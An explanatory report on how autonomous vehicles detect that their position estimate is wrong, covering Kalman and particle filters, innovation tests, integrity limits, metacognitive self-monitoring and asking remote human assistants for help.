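# How an autonomous vehicle that knows it is lost can ask for human help or discount a faulty sensor

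## What does it mean for a vehicle to be lost, and to know it?

An autonomous vehicle is a car, aircraft, submersible or wheeled robot that senses its surroundings and chooses its own movements. To reach a destination, it has to work out where it is, which engineers call localization. Its software computes this position from indirect, noisy sensor measurements, and the result is sometimes wrong. One practical argument for giving machines self-knowledge is that a vehicle that recognises such a mistake can ask a person for help, or stop relying on the sensor that caused it, instead of continuing with the wrong position.

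### How a vehicle works out where it is

The oldest way to track position is dead reckoning, which means starting from a known point and adding up how far, and in which direction, the vehicle has moved. On a wheeled vehicle, an encoder counts the turns of each wheel, and turns times circumference gives distance. An inertial measurement unit has gyroscopes, which measure how fast the vehicle rotates, and accelerometers, which measure the forces on it. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), the software adds up the rotation to get the vehicle's orientation, uses the orientation to subtract gravity from the measured acceleration, adds up what remains to get velocity, and adds up velocity to get position.

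Each of those sums also adds up the errors, and the result is drift. Inertial drift grows quickly because one error causes another. If the computed orientation is off by a tenth of a degree, the software subtracts gravity in slightly the wrong direction and calculates a false acceleration of about 0.017 metres per second squared. Distance is half the acceleration times the time squared, so after one minute the software has added about 30 m of movement that never happened. Wheel counts measure distance much more accurately, but wheels slip, and a small error in heading sends the whole computed path off to one side.

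Engineers often express drift as a percentage of the distance travelled. *Spiking Neural-Invariant Kalman Fusion for Accurate Localization Using Low-Cost IMUs* (2026) does so over stretches of 100 to 800 m. If we assume a round figure of 1%, a car is 20 m from where its software puts it after 2 km of dead reckoning. A constant heading error of just over half a degree would cause this. Twenty metres is more than the width of five motorway lanes, and where streets run close together, the software would place the car on the wrong street. The wheel sensors and inertial unit can't reveal the mistake, because neither measures the position of anything outside the vehicle.

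So the vehicle needs position fixes from outside. A satellite receiver takes signals from at least four satellites and solves for three coordinates plus the error of its own clock. *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Reid, Houts and colleagues at Ford (2019), reports that GPS, the American system, is accurate to between 1 and 5 m under open sky. The paper derives how precisely a self-driving car has to know its position, and concludes that the sideways error on local streets must stay within 0.29 m. Plain GPS misses that limit even under open sky, and it gets worse or disappears between tall buildings or in a tunnel.

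Map matching can make up for gaps in GPS. The operator first surveys an area and stores a detailed map of it. The vehicle later finds its position by matching live camera images or lidar scans (lidar measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses) to the stored map. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, says it does this rather than rely solely on GPS. But *BEVMAPMATCH* (2026) points out that most camera-based methods for areas with poor satellite reception still assume a rough satellite fix and search only a small neighbourhood around it. If that fix is badly wrong, the software searches the wrong neighbourhood and may find a false match, because many streets look alike.

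Software combines these sources in a cycle of prediction and correction that repeats for as long as the vehicle runs. What it carries from one round to the next is a "belief", a technical term for a spread of probability over all the places where the vehicle might be. The prediction step shifts that spread by the movement the vehicle has just attempted and widens it, because movement is never exact. The correction step compares each possible place with the latest sensor reading and raises or lowers its probability accordingly. In symbols, with x for a position now, x′ for a position one step ago, u for the commanded movement and z for the reading:

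predicted(x) = sum over all x′ of P(x | x′, u) × belief(x′)

belief(x) = η × P(z | x) × predicted(x)

Here P(x | x′, u) is the chance that command u takes the vehicle from x′ to x, P(z | x) is the chance of getting reading z at x, and η rescales the results so they add up to one.

Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot in a hallway. It starts at 2 m and drives forward 0.5 m, with a typical error of 0.1 m because its wheels slip, so its predicted position is 2.5 m, give or take 0.1 m. According to the map, the next door should then be 2.4 m ahead. A range sensor with a typical error of 0.05 m reads 2.4 m, so the estimate stays at about 2.5 m and becomes more certain. If the example is changed so that the sensor reads 2.3 m, the reading implies a position of 2.6 m. The difference between the actual and predicted readings, here 0.1 m, is called the innovation. Because the sensor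 is twice as precise as the prediction, it gets four times the weight (ignoring any doubt about the starting point), so the estimate moves four fifths of the way from 2.5 m to 2.6 m, to 2.58 m. Its typical error shrinks to about 0.045 m.

A position estimate is a best guess with a stated uncertainty, and the calculation of that uncertainty can go wrong. In the Kalman filter, a widely used version of the cycle, the new uncertainty depends on how noisy the designers assumed the sensor to be, not on what the sensor actually read. If the range sensor in the hallway had read 1.4 m, a metre off, the stated error would still have shrunk to the same 0.045 m. The reading would have been strong evidence that something was wrong, but the filter would have reported less uncertainty than before unless a separate check tested the size of the innovation.

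### Right, lost, and lost with confidence

In this report, a vehicle is lost when its estimate of its own position is too wrong or too uncertain for its task, whether or not it can detect this. In ordinary speech, a lost vehicle is often one that its owners cannot find, such as Autosub2, a research submersible that disappeared under an Antarctic ice shelf. *Autonomy and Unmanned Vehicles* (MahmoudZadeh, Powers and Bairam Zadeh, 2018) cites Autosub2 as a warning.

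Reid and colleagues define this precisely with two terms borrowed from aviation. The protection level is the vehicle's running estimate of the largest error its position could have. The alert limit is the largest protection level the task allows. Comparing both with the true error, which the vehicle never observes, distinguishes three situations. The figures below are invented, except for the limit of 0.29 m for a local street.

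| Situation | Stated bound on the error | True error | What the vehicle does if left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right about where it is | 0.2 m | 0.1 m | Drives on, correctly |
| Lost, and the stated uncertainty shows it | 25 m | 20 m | Can register that the bound exceeds the limit, and respond |
| Lost and confident | 0.2 m | 20 m | Drives on, wrongly |

Reid and colleagues call these nominal operation, unavailability and hazardously misleading information. (They also have a milder case, in which the true error exceeds the stated bound but stays inside the limit. The bound is wrong and the car is still in its lane.)

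In the column of stated bounds, a vehicle that is right and a vehicle that is lost and confident both report 0.2 m, so the route-planning software receives the same number in either case. This makes being lost and confident the most dangerous of the three. A vehicle can respond to a large stated uncertainty, but if the stated uncertainty is falsely small, it continues at full speed, matches stop signs and lane edges from the map to a street where they do not exist, and does not call for help. Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of automated vehicles, made the same point about remote helpers in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*. He said frequent calls may be expensive, but the safety problem is the vehicle that should have called and "is driving confused without realizing it".

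Integrity is the degree to which a navigation system can be trusted to warn in time when its error becomes dangerous. It protects against a vehicle being lost but confident of its position. Reid and colleagues start from a hundredfold improvement in road safety and derive a tolerable failure rate similar to the one in a hundred million per hour that they cite from aviation and rail. Integrity alone is easy to achieve. A car that always stated an error bound of one kilometre would almost never be lost and confident, but it couldn't drive with a bound that large. The difficulty is keeping the bound small enough to drive with and still large enough to contain the true error.

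How small the error must be depends on the task. For driver-assistance features on local streets, *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) gives a sideways limit of 1.93 m for telling which road the car is on, 0.89 m for telling which lane, and 0.21 m for keeping within the lane. A car with a sideways error of one metre is therefore lost when choosing a lane but not when choosing a turning. The drifting car in the example above is 20 m out, so it is lost for all three tasks.

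### What "know" means here

The kidnapped robot problem is a standard robotics test for a machine that is lost but confident of its position. Someone picks up a robot that has been tracking its position accurately and puts it down somewhere else, and the software gets no signal that this has happened. *SLAP* (2015), a planning method for mobile robots, handles the problem with a single yes-or-no flag. When the innovations (the differences between predicted and actual measurements) stay high over successive readings, the flag switches on, and the software replaces its small stated uncertainty with one so large that the robot could be almost anywhere on the map. The robot still doesn't know where it is, but its stated uncertainty now matches its situation, and it can begin to search.

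That flag is enough for the vehicle to count as knowing it is lost. Self-knowledge, in this sense, is information that a system holds about its own state, abilities and reliability and can use in deciding what to do. It does not imply consciousness, and whether it amounts to more than a good alarm is a separate question. If a large uncertainty is recorded in a log file but never reaches the planner, it does not count as self-knowledge, because the vehicle drives exactly as it would have without it. MahmoudZadeh and colleagues use the same functional sense when they write that an unmanned vehicle should be aware of its internal state and capabilities, so that it can assess whether its current goal is achievable.

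### Lost in the scene

A vehicle can also have its position right to the centimetre and still not understand its situation. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that arrives at a construction site, which is outside the conditions the car was designed for. The car calls a remote operator, who guides it through and then hands back control. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) mentions smaller problems, such as an object that the software cannot classify or a road user whose hand gestures it cannot interpret.

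This can reasonably count as being lost in a wider sense, because the same three situations recur. The software may read the scene correctly, it may misread it or fail to read it and report low confidence, or it may misread it and report high confidence. MahmoudZadeh and colleagues draw on Mica Endsley's well-known account of situation awareness, which divides it into perceiving what is around, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A car can perceive its surroundings perfectly and still fail to comprehend them. For example, the software may locate the man in the orange vest correctly but be unable to tell reliably whether he is waving the car on or telling it to stay put.

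The wider case is harder to measure. Position error is measured in metres, so an engineer can set a limit and compare the estimated error with it. There is no equally natural unit for how badly a car has misunderstood a hand gesture. The software can give a confidence score, but the score is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning that the system is right about 90% of the time when its score is 90%.

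### What the vehicle can do about it

When a vehicle's software detects that it is lost, the vehicle can ask a person, who may recognise the street or the gesture at a glance. It can also discount a sensor. In the hallway example, this would mean raising the range sensor's assumed error from 0.05 m to 0.5 m, which would cut the sensor's weight in the correction from 80% to about 4%. The vehicle can also slow down, which shortens its braking distance and gives it more readings per metre, or it can stop.

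Most of the official terms for how road vehicles ask for help and stop come from J3016, a standard by the engineering body SAE International. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver. In remote assistance, a distant person gives such a vehicle information or advice, and the vehicle continues to drive itself. In remote driving, the distant person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. According to Brettin and colleagues, a remote assistant usually sets waypoints with a mouse and keyboard, while a remote driver typically has a steering wheel and pedals.

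The boundary between the two matters for safety because it determines who has to react when something goes wrong. BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines remote assistance to exclude the driving task itself, the fallback when the system fails, and any immediate safety-critical intervention. Under this definition, a lost car that is about to hit something must prevent the collision itself, without relying on the remote assistant.

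A car that cannot safely continue is supposed to enter a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as being parked off the road. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium on automated-vehicle safety, describes this as the designed response to circumstances beyond the system's abilities, and adds that the vehicle can request remote assistance when it meets them. Brettin and colleagues warn that stopping does not necessarily reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Several of them had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection and brakes in a straight line on a city street with another vehicle behind it, and found that this could be unsafe under their assumptions. Pulling off the road instead requires some idea of where the edge of the road is, which a lost vehicle may not have.

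## What does self-knowledge add that a simple alarm does not?

A delivery robot that drives to its charger whenever its battery falls below 15% has self-knowledge in the modest sense used here, though it uses only a threshold and a fixed response. The case for giving vehicles richer self-knowledge is that such rules handle some failures badly.

### The argument, step by step

1. A vehicle that works in the open world will meet failures that its designers did not foresee.
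2. A vehicle that represents its own state, abilities and reliability can notice these failures, because events stop matching its predictions.
3. Having noticed a failure, the vehicle can choose between asking a person, discounting a sensor and stopping.
4. A vehicle that makes this choice will do better on average than one that carries on regardless.
5. So a vehicle with self-knowledge will fail less often, or less badly.

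The claim about unforeseen failures is the easiest to accept. In *Self-aware Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bellman, Landauer and colleagues (2020) argue that rules fixed at design time have limited value for machines in unpredictable surroundings, such as a Mars rover. *A self-help guide for autonomous systems* describes machines that follow their programming into failure, in some cases over an actual cliff, because nobody programmed a response to their situation.

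A vehicle can notice a failure that nobody anticipated by predicting what should happen when everything works and checking whether it does. If a car's software predicts a junction in 40 m and none appears, the mismatch shows up whether the cause is wheel slip, a dirty lens or a road layout that changed last week. A simple alarm can also test for a mismatch, so any advantage of a rich self-model has to come from what the vehicle does next. That advantage also depends on the vehicle judging itself correctly, which machines often fail to do, and on help being useful enough to justify asking for it.

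### Where the argument comes from

*Self-awareness in mobile robots* (Lim, 1992) defines self-awareness as a robot's ability to detect and deal with operational abnormalities on its own. Lim's robot, SmartyCat, was meant to do this at several levels. If a hardware failure disabled one behaviour, the robot would substitute another that did the same job. If the failure was serious, it would abandon its mission and start a new one to correct the problem.

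John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, wrote in *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995) that a robot will often have to conclude that it cannot answer a question from memory and must look for information outside. He proposed to express this kind of ignorance with relative consistency, an idea from the logician Kurt Gödel. Roughly, a set of facts leaves a question open if either answer can be added without contradiction. Suppose a car has recorded one left turn, 300 m of travel and a row of brick houses, and this record fits both Hill Street and the parallel Mill Street. The car cannot work out which street it is on by doing more computation on the same record. It needs new information, such as a street sign, a satellite fix or a person's answer.

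In *Notes on Self-Awareness* (2004), McCarthy imagined a program that drives a car while a higher-level program observes and modifies it. He compared this to a man driving to work who realises that he needs cigarettes and is about to pass a shop. Less than a month later, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a workshop in Washington, which Amir, Anderson and Chaudhri (2007) described in *Report on DARPA Workshop on Self-Aware Computer Systems*. McCarthy's notes and the workshop report both use batteries as an example, but neither uses a lost vehicle.

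Vehicle engineers were already working on similar ideas. By 2005, the National Academies' *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* had described a planning system that received "self-awareness information" from a monitoring and diagnosis system. *Self-Aware Vehicles*, a 2016 NASA paper by Gregory, Leonard and Scotti, described craft that assess their own capabilities and complete or change the mission accordingly. DARPA returned to the subject in 2019 with its Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme. According to Nextgov's *DARPA Wants AI to Tell You When It's Dumb* (2019), officials wanted systems that could assess their expertise at a task and tell people when it was lacking.

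In *Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2018) lists eleven terms that begin with "self-", from self-healing to self-creation, and complains that they are poorly understood. It helps to ask what each property lets a machine do that it couldn't do otherwise.

### Three kinds of self-knowledge in one lost car

The workshop report separates self-monitoring, self-explanation and explicit self-awareness, which is a useful start. The car from the previous section is 20 m from where its software puts it after 2 km of dead reckoning, and it can have any of the three.

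Self-monitoring means that a system checks its internal processes and intervenes in them for a purpose. It requires no general reasoning, and Amir and colleagues give operating systems and insects as examples. In the lost car, a flag like the kidnapped robot's would count as self-monitoring, together with a planning rule that slows the car when the stated uncertainty is large.

Self-explanation is a system's ability to recount and justify its actions and inferences. The lost car could report that it last had a satellite fix 2 km ago, that it has relied on wheel counts since, and that it turned left because the map showed a junction. This information would be valuable to an investigator, but it would help the car only if the planner used it too.

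Explicit self-awareness requires a full self-model that covers the system's history, situation, abilities, goals and knowledge. The system must be able to use this model in its general reasoning and communicate it to others. With such a model, the car's software could work out that the error began when the satellite signal dropped out and that the wheel sensors can't correct it. It could also work out that the camera could correct the error with a clear view of a street sign, and that a remote assistant might recognise the street.

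The workshop report gives an example of this kind of reasoning. Someone asks a system whether any team used radar to identify landmarks in DARPA's vehicle challenge. The system works out that it doesn't know, that it needs someone who does, and that the roboticist Sebastian Thrun may know or may know who does. A lost vehicle could use the same reasoning to ask a remote assistant which street it is on.

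### Putting a diagnosis between the alarm and the response

The most detailed design for turning an alarm into a sensible response is the metacognitive loop, which Anderson and Perlis (2005) set out in *Logic, self-awareness and self-improvement*. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking. They wanted to overcome brittleness, the tendency of software to fail when conditions differ even slightly from those it was built for. *Toward Domain-Neutral Human-Level Metacognition* (Anderson, Schmill and colleagues, 2007) describes the loop's three steps in full.

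In the "note" step, the software compares its expectations with its observations. The expectations depend on what the system is doing, so a braking car has different ones from an accelerating car. In the "assess" step, the software works out how serious the mismatch is and what probably caused it. In the "guide" step, it ranks the possible responses by expected benefit and tries the best one. It then continues monitoring, including whether the repair is working. If the repair fails, the software can try another, revise its diagnosis, give up on the task or ask for help.

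Each step draws on its own catalogue of linked concepts, one for signs of trouble, one for kinds of failure, and one for responses. Earlier versions had no catalogue of failures and went straight from sign to response, as an alarm does. Anderson and colleagues added the failure catalogue because a sign can have several causes, any of which can also produce other signs.

Suppose a car's camera shows houses where its map has a junction. If the lens is dirty, the car should discount the camera. If the road layout has changed, it should discount the map. If the car has drifted 20 m from its estimated position, the camera is right and the estimate is wrong. A fixed rule of discounting whichever sensor disagrees with the estimate works for the dirty lens. If the car has drifted, the same rule removes the best evidence of the error, and the car keeps assigning high confidence to the wrong position.

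Designers have to list the failures in the catalogues, but the metacognitive loop keeps the categories general so that they can also cover failures the designers didn't foresee. "Sensor failure", for example, divides into a sensor that reports nothing and a sensor that reports faulty data, and a new kind of fault will often fit one of these even if no engineer has ever seen it. The designers still need to have foreseen the category and given the vehicle a response that works.

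The evidence for the loop comes mostly from small demonstrations. In one, Anderson and colleagues used programs that learn by trial and error to collect rewards on an eight-by-eight grid. After 10,000 moves, they abruptly changed the rewards. The bigger the change, the worse the standard learning programs performed. A crude version of the loop, which discarded everything it had learned after three violated expectations, did significantly better than the standard programs when the change was large. A more careful version, which chose between doing nothing, adjusting its learning and starting again, beat the standard programs overall but did worse for some moderate changes.

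That supports diagnosis less strongly than it may seem to. The crude version is essentially an alarm with one fixed response, and it helped a lot. The careful version also had an easy diagnosis to make, since only one thing could go wrong and it had three possible responses. A car in traffic has more possible faults and more possible responses, and it can't start over from scratch after a bad guess.

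Whether a diagnosis is worth having depends on how often it is right and on how varied the causes are. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dirty lens causes 80% of the mismatches between camera and map. A rule that always discounts the camera is then right 80% of the time, and a diagnosis that is right 70% of the time makes things worse. If three causes are equally common, the fixed rule is right only a third of the time, and the same diagnosis is a large improvement. (This treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they are not: the rule's mistakes include the drifting car.)

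### Choosing a response that fits the fault

A diagnosis is useful only if the vehicle can relate it to what it is trying to do. To make this possible, Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, propose that automated vehicles carry an explicit self-representation, a set of internal models from which the system can infer its own state and assess its possible actions. The models cover the vehicle's shape, its dynamics (for example, how hard it can currently brake or steer), its hardware and software architecture, its capabilities, and requirements such as how quickly each controller must respond. The capability models include measures of current performance, and the architecture model records which capabilities depend on which others, so the system can trace a degraded sensor to the manoeuvres it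 affects.

The planner then works with two sets of actions. One contains the actions that the surroundings permit, and the other contains the actions that the vehicle's present abilities permit. The vehicle may choose only from the overlap:

admissible actions = actions the surroundings allow ∩ actions the vehicle's abilities allow

Nolte and colleagues illustrate this with two automated cars that need to go straight through an intersection. The blue car has lost its view to the rear and can't tell whether another vehicle is close behind, so it should not brake harshly, but it can see everything it needs to cross. The red car has lost its view to the left and can't see one arm of the intersection, so its only safe option is to stop.

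A simple sensor alarm would trigger the same response in both cars. If that response were to stop, the blue car would block the intersection for no reason. If it were to continue, the red car would drive into traffic it couldn't see. This is a thought experiment, so it can't show that real cars would choose correctly, but it does show that any single fixed response would be wrong for one of the two cars.

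A car's position estimate may be too poor to identify its lane but good enough to identify its road. A self-model that records both facts could rule out a lane change that relies on the map but still let the car follow the road to a place where it can stop.

A vehicle's possible responses are always limited. *Expecting the Unexpected* (2020) describes a vehicle in a factory yard that finds a large unknown object in its way and can push it aside, go round it or call for help. To investigate the object, the vehicle may need sensors, arms or access to security cameras that its ordinary job doesn't require. The designers have to provide these in advance, without knowing what the object will be.

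### Asking a question that a helper can answer

A car whose alarm has gone off can send a remote assistant its video and a message that localization has failed. The assistant then has to work out what the car has got wrong. A car with a self-model can do part of this work first. It can report that everything it has sensed since its last satellite fix fits both Hill Street and Mill Street, and ask which one it is on.

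Anderson and colleagues demonstrated the principle with ALFRED, a program that takes typed orders for moving trains. When a user tells it to send "the Metro" to Boston and it doesn't know the word, ALFRED asks what "Metro" means. The user replies that it is another word for Metroliner, and ALFRED carries out the order. With a bare error message, the user would have had to guess which part of the sentence caused the problem.

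A narrow question also produces an answer that the software can treat as one more sensor reading. If the two streets start out equally likely, and assistants name the right street 95% of the time, the answer "Hill Street" raises that street's probability from 50% to 95%. A vague reply such as "You look fine to me" is much harder to include in the calculation.

### Where a simple alarm is enough

Amir and colleagues concede that a system can be adaptive and robust without explicit self-awareness, or even general reasoning. They add that many researchers expect self-awareness to become necessary for systems more robust than current ones, but their report includes no experiment to support this forecast.

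Redundancy is the main alternative. Nolte and colleagues consider a car with duplicates of everything, including sensors, computers and software, each built differently so that one flaw does not affect them all. If one unit fails, the others outvote it, so faults hardly ever affect the car's driving and it has little need to adapt its behaviour to them. They argue that the car would still have to recognise when it was about to leave the conditions it was designed for, and that full duplication is expensive and limited by what sensors can physically do. The objection about expense weakens as sensors become cheaper, but the one about design conditions is stronger, because three working sensors can give matching readings of a construction site that none of the software was designed to handle.

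Alarms are also fast. If the brakes fail, the car shouldn't wait for a diagnosis before it responds. Nolte and colleagues note that decisions about manoeuvres can take seconds, while some errors need correction much sooner. They want the car to have both a planner that accounts for its remaining abilities and, where necessary, a separate fallback layer that reacts at once.

Self-knowledge can also cause failures, so it is worth adding only if it prevents more than it causes. Schlatow, Möstl and colleagues (2017) warn in *Self-Awareness in Autonomous Automotive Systems* that if each layer of a vehicle monitors and adapts itself separately, the layers may make conflicting decisions, with possibly catastrophic effects. For instance, one program might slow an overheating processor just as another requests more computing power to interpret a blurred image. A battery alarm doesn't have this problem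 because it does only one thing.

### Who monitors the monitor?

One objection is that if a car needs a monitor because its position software can fail, the monitor would seem to need one too, since it is also software, and so on without end. Some designs plainly raise this problem. Bellman and colleagues describe systems that can reason about their own self-awareness processes, and the metacognitive loop has to monitor its own repairs.

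A fallible monitor can be enough if it fails on different occasions from the system it monitors. Suppose the position software is dangerously wrong on one trip in 1,000, and the monitor misses one such error in 100. If the misses are unrelated to the causes of the errors, the car will be dangerously wrong without warning on one trip in 100,000. The monitor has made such errors without warning a hundred times rarer, and if that is safe enough, it does not need a second monitor to check it.

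That figure depends heavily on the assumption that the failures are unrelated. If one dangerous error in ten instead comes from a fault that also makes the monitor miss the error, such as an outdated map that both programs use, unwarned failures rise to about one trip in 9,200. Adding a second monitor that uses the same map improves this only to about one in 10,000. If the second monitor is equally fallible but doesn't use the map, and its misses are unrelated to the first monitor's, the rate improves to about one in 900,000. Adding monitors therefore helps little unless they depend on different things. Each one also adds false alarms, and a car that stops for no reason is a hazard too.

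McCarthy reached a similar view of the regress from logic. A machine gains little, he thought, from the bare statement that it is aware that it is aware. What should be useful are statements of the form "if X happens, I will be aware of Y", and he wrote out two of them for a battery. In one, the machine knows that whenever its battery is low, it will be aware of it:

Knows(Machine, for every situation s: LowBattery(s) → Aware(LowBattery(s)))

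In the other, the machine knows that this is not guaranteed, perhaps because a sensor is broken:

Knows(Machine, not for every situation s: LowBattery(s) → Aware(LowBattery(s)))

A simple alarm is silent both when nothing is wrong and when the alarm itself is broken, and it cannot represent the difference. A similar problem arises when a car that checks its position against satellite fixes enters a tunnel. The check can't raise an alarm there because it has no fixes to compare with the car's estimated position. If the car's self-model records that the check needs a satellite signal, the planner can stop treating silence as evidence that the estimate is right, and increase the stated uncertainty with every metre until the car leaves the tunnel.

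## How can a vehicle detect that its position estimate is wrong?

A vehicle in service can't measure its own position error, because it would need to know its true position. *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the danger of a wrong position as something that software has to infer from statistics and models. In practice, the software looks for contradictions among its readings, predictions and stated uncertainties. This catches many errors, but an estimate can be badly wrong without contradicting any of them.

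### The innovation test

Even in a healthy vehicle, readings rarely match predictions exactly, because both contain noise. The innovation test decides whether the difference is too large for ordinary noise to explain. In a Kalman filter it takes three lines, which *Mobility-Aware Localization in mmWave Channel* (2025) sets out in roughly this form:

innovation: y = z − ẑ

expected covariance: S = HPHᵀ + R

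squared normalised distance: d² = yᵀS⁻¹y

Here z is the reading and ẑ the predicted reading. P is the covariance of the predicted position, a table whose diagonal entries are variances, or squares of typical errors. H converts errors in position into errors in the reading, and R is the covariance of the sensor's noise. S is the spread the innovations should have if the filter's assumptions are right. Dividing by S measures the innovation in typical errors instead of metres, so a 6 m innovation counts for a lot when the typical error is 1 m and very little when it is 20 m.

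If the errors follow a bell curve, d² follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the reading has numbers. The designer picks a tolerable rate of false alarms and looks up the matching threshold. For a reading with two numbers, the chance that d² exceeds t is e^(−t/2), so d² stays below 9.21 for 99% of readings when the vehicle is working properly.

Suppose a satellite fix gives a position east and north. On each axis the prediction has a variance of 4 m² and the sensor has a variance of 5 m², so S is 9 m² on each axis. The fix arrives 6 m east and 9 m north of the predicted position:

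d² = 6²/9 + 9²/9 = 117/9 = 13

The d² of 13 is above 9.21, so the fix fails the test. If the filter's assumptions were right, a d² of 13 or more would occur about once in 665 fixes.

The result is strong evidence that the prediction and the measurement disagree by more than their stated uncertainties allow, but it doesn't show which is wrong. The satellite signal may have bounced off a building, or the wheels may have slipped. It is also possible that nothing is broken and the designers set the sensor variance too low. With a variance of 20 m² instead of 5 m², the same fix gives a d² of about 4.9 and passes. The vehicle has to use other sensors to find the cause.

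The test fixes the problem with the robot in the hallway, whose range sensor read 1.4 m when the filter predicted 2.4 m. Without the test, the filter would have become more certain after that reading. The reading's d² is 80, above the 99% threshold of 6.63 for a single number, so the test would have made the filter discard it.

### How large an error has to be before the test catches it

A healthy vehicle that takes one fix per second would fail a 99% threshold 36 times an hour, so designers often choose a much looser one. In *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reject the range to a satellite only when it is more than five typical errors from the prediction. With about 16 satellite ranges per second and perfectly bell-shaped noise, that threshold would produce one false rejection in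 roughly 30 hours, but it also lets smaller faults through.

The smallest fault the test can catch depends mainly on how accurate the prediction is. *Two stage GNSS outlier detection for graph optimization based GNSS-RTK/INS/odometer fusion* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports 20,000 simulated trials in which a ground vehicle predicted its own movement for up to a minute without satellites. After 30 seconds on inertial sensors alone, the prediction's typical error had grown to 16 m, and the test caught a 10 m error in the returning signal only 2.08% of the time. When the software also used wheel data, the typical error was 0.76 m and the test caught 99.58% of the same errors, with false alarms in 0.12% of trials. After 60 seconds, the detection rate with wheel data fell to 73.72%. The test is therefore weakest after a long gap, when the position estimate has also had the most time to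 go wrong.

Song and colleagues then added 60 faults of 10 to 20 m to a recording from a real ground vehicle. Their test caught all 60, even after a simulated one-minute gap, with the threshold set for a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% per test. A simpler check, which compares each satellite range with the signal's Doppler shift, missed the two faulty signals that arrived first after the gap, because it needs a valid reading from the moment before. The version without wheel data also caught all 60, which is surprising given the simulation results. This is probably because the count covers every pair of satellites the software compared, which gave the test several chances to catch each fault. One recording with large, abrupt faults is an easy test, and the simulated figures are probably a better guide to how quickly the check weakens.

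Gradual faults are harder to catch than abrupt ones. Hu and colleagues added errors to the satellite data from a drive in Hong Kong. When the range to one satellite jumped by 60 m, the early checks screened it out. When the error grew by 2 m per second to a maximum of 80 m, the test for a fault in that satellite reached only 73% of its threshold, and a different check raised the alarm for only one second. A slowly growing error can gradually shift the position estimate, so that each new prediction already contains most of the error and the innovation (the difference between the measurement and the prediction) stays small.

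One remedy is to average d² over many innovations. If each reading contains two numbers, the average should be 2. A persistently higher average suggests that the stated uncertainty is too small, even if no single reading fails. *Mobility-Aware Localization in mmWave Channel* describes a filter that rescales its assumed noise by a factor of 0.5 to 2 when the average drifts from its expected value.

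*Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) points out that once the filter has rejected readings with large innovations, the d² values of the remaining readings no longer follow the chi-square distribution, and their average is too low. Suppose the innovations are typically twice as large as the filter assumes. The average d² is then 8 over all readings, which is an obvious warning, but only 3.7 over the readings that passed a threshold of 9.21. The software should therefore count rejections as well, because the filter would be rejecting about 32% of its readings instead of 1%.

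The software should also treat a run of rejections as a sign that the position estimate itself may be wrong, as the flag in the *SLAP* planner does. If the car that has drifted 20 m still has an estimated variance of 4 m², a correct satellite fix has a d² of 400/9, or about 44, and the gate discards it, along with the correct fixes that follow.

Some researchers call this kind of mismatch detection self-awareness. *Self-awareness in intelligent vehicles* (Kanapram, Marin-Plaza and colleagues, 2020) replaces the hand-written prediction with one the vehicle learns from normal drives, using its position together with signals such as steering and motor power. The vehicle flags an abnormality when its observations stop matching the learned model's predictions. This method can detect more kinds of problems than a position filter can, but the logic is the same as in the innovation test.

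### Particle filters and the kidnapped robot

The belief in a Kalman filter has a single peak, so it can't represent a car that is equally likely to be on Hill Street or on the parallel Mill Street. Averaging the two would put the car among the houses in between. A particle filter can represent both possibilities because it stores the belief as a large set of guesses, called particles, each a complete position and heading. In each round, the software moves every particle by the commanded movement plus a random error and weights it by how well the latest reading fits that position. It then draws a new set of particles at random in proportion to the weights, which tends to copy the guesses that fit well and drop the others.

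Particle filters are good at finding a position without an initial estimate. The software scatters particles, each a possible position, over the whole map. Gammelli and colleagues explain that as the robot moves and gathers readings, particles that don't fit the readings disappear and those near the true position accumulate.

Particle filters are much worse at the kidnapped robot problem, which *Particle Filters in Robotics* (2013) calls the most difficult variant of localization. Before the robot is moved, it has been tracking its position well, so all its particles sit close together around the old position. Redrawing only copies existing particles, so none appears near the true position, even if they all fit the new readings very poorly. The filter copies the ones that fit least badly, and the set can stay tightly packed around the wrong spot.

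The evidence of the mistake lies in the weights before the software rescales them to add up to one. Rescaling preserves which particles fit better than others, but removes the fact that all of them fit badly. Augmented Monte Carlo localization (Monte Carlo localization is the usual name for finding a position with a particle filter) keeps two running averages of the raw weights. One, w_fast, follows how well the sensor data have fitted recently, and the other, w_slow, follows how well they have fitted over a long period. In each round, the software replaces each particle with a random guess with probability

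max(0, 1 − w_fast / w_slow)

If w_fast is 0.02 and w_slow is 0.05, the probability is 1 − 0.4, or 60%, so about 600 of 1,000 particles would land at random over the map. If one lands near the robot's true position, it fits far better than the rest and multiplies, w_fast rises again, and the random guesses stop.

The two averages also keep the robot from overreacting to a single bad reading. Suppose that each reading moves w_fast a tenth of the way to the latest value and w_slow a thousandth of the way, and that the fit suddenly drops from 0.05 to 0.01. The probability of a random guess is about 8% after one bad reading, perhaps caused by somebody walking past, and rises to roughly 60% after 13 in a row.

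*Monte Carlo-Based Indoor UAV Localization in Dynamic Environments* (2026) simulated a drone with four range sensors and suddenly moved it to a different place in a two-room office. A filter with this rule took 2.9 seconds to recover, and one without it took 16.9 seconds.

But the rule compares the robot only with its own past. A robot that has been lost since startup has two equally poor averages, so the formula gives zero. A crowd that blocks a robot's sensors can lower w_fast and trigger random guesses even when the robot's position estimate is correct.

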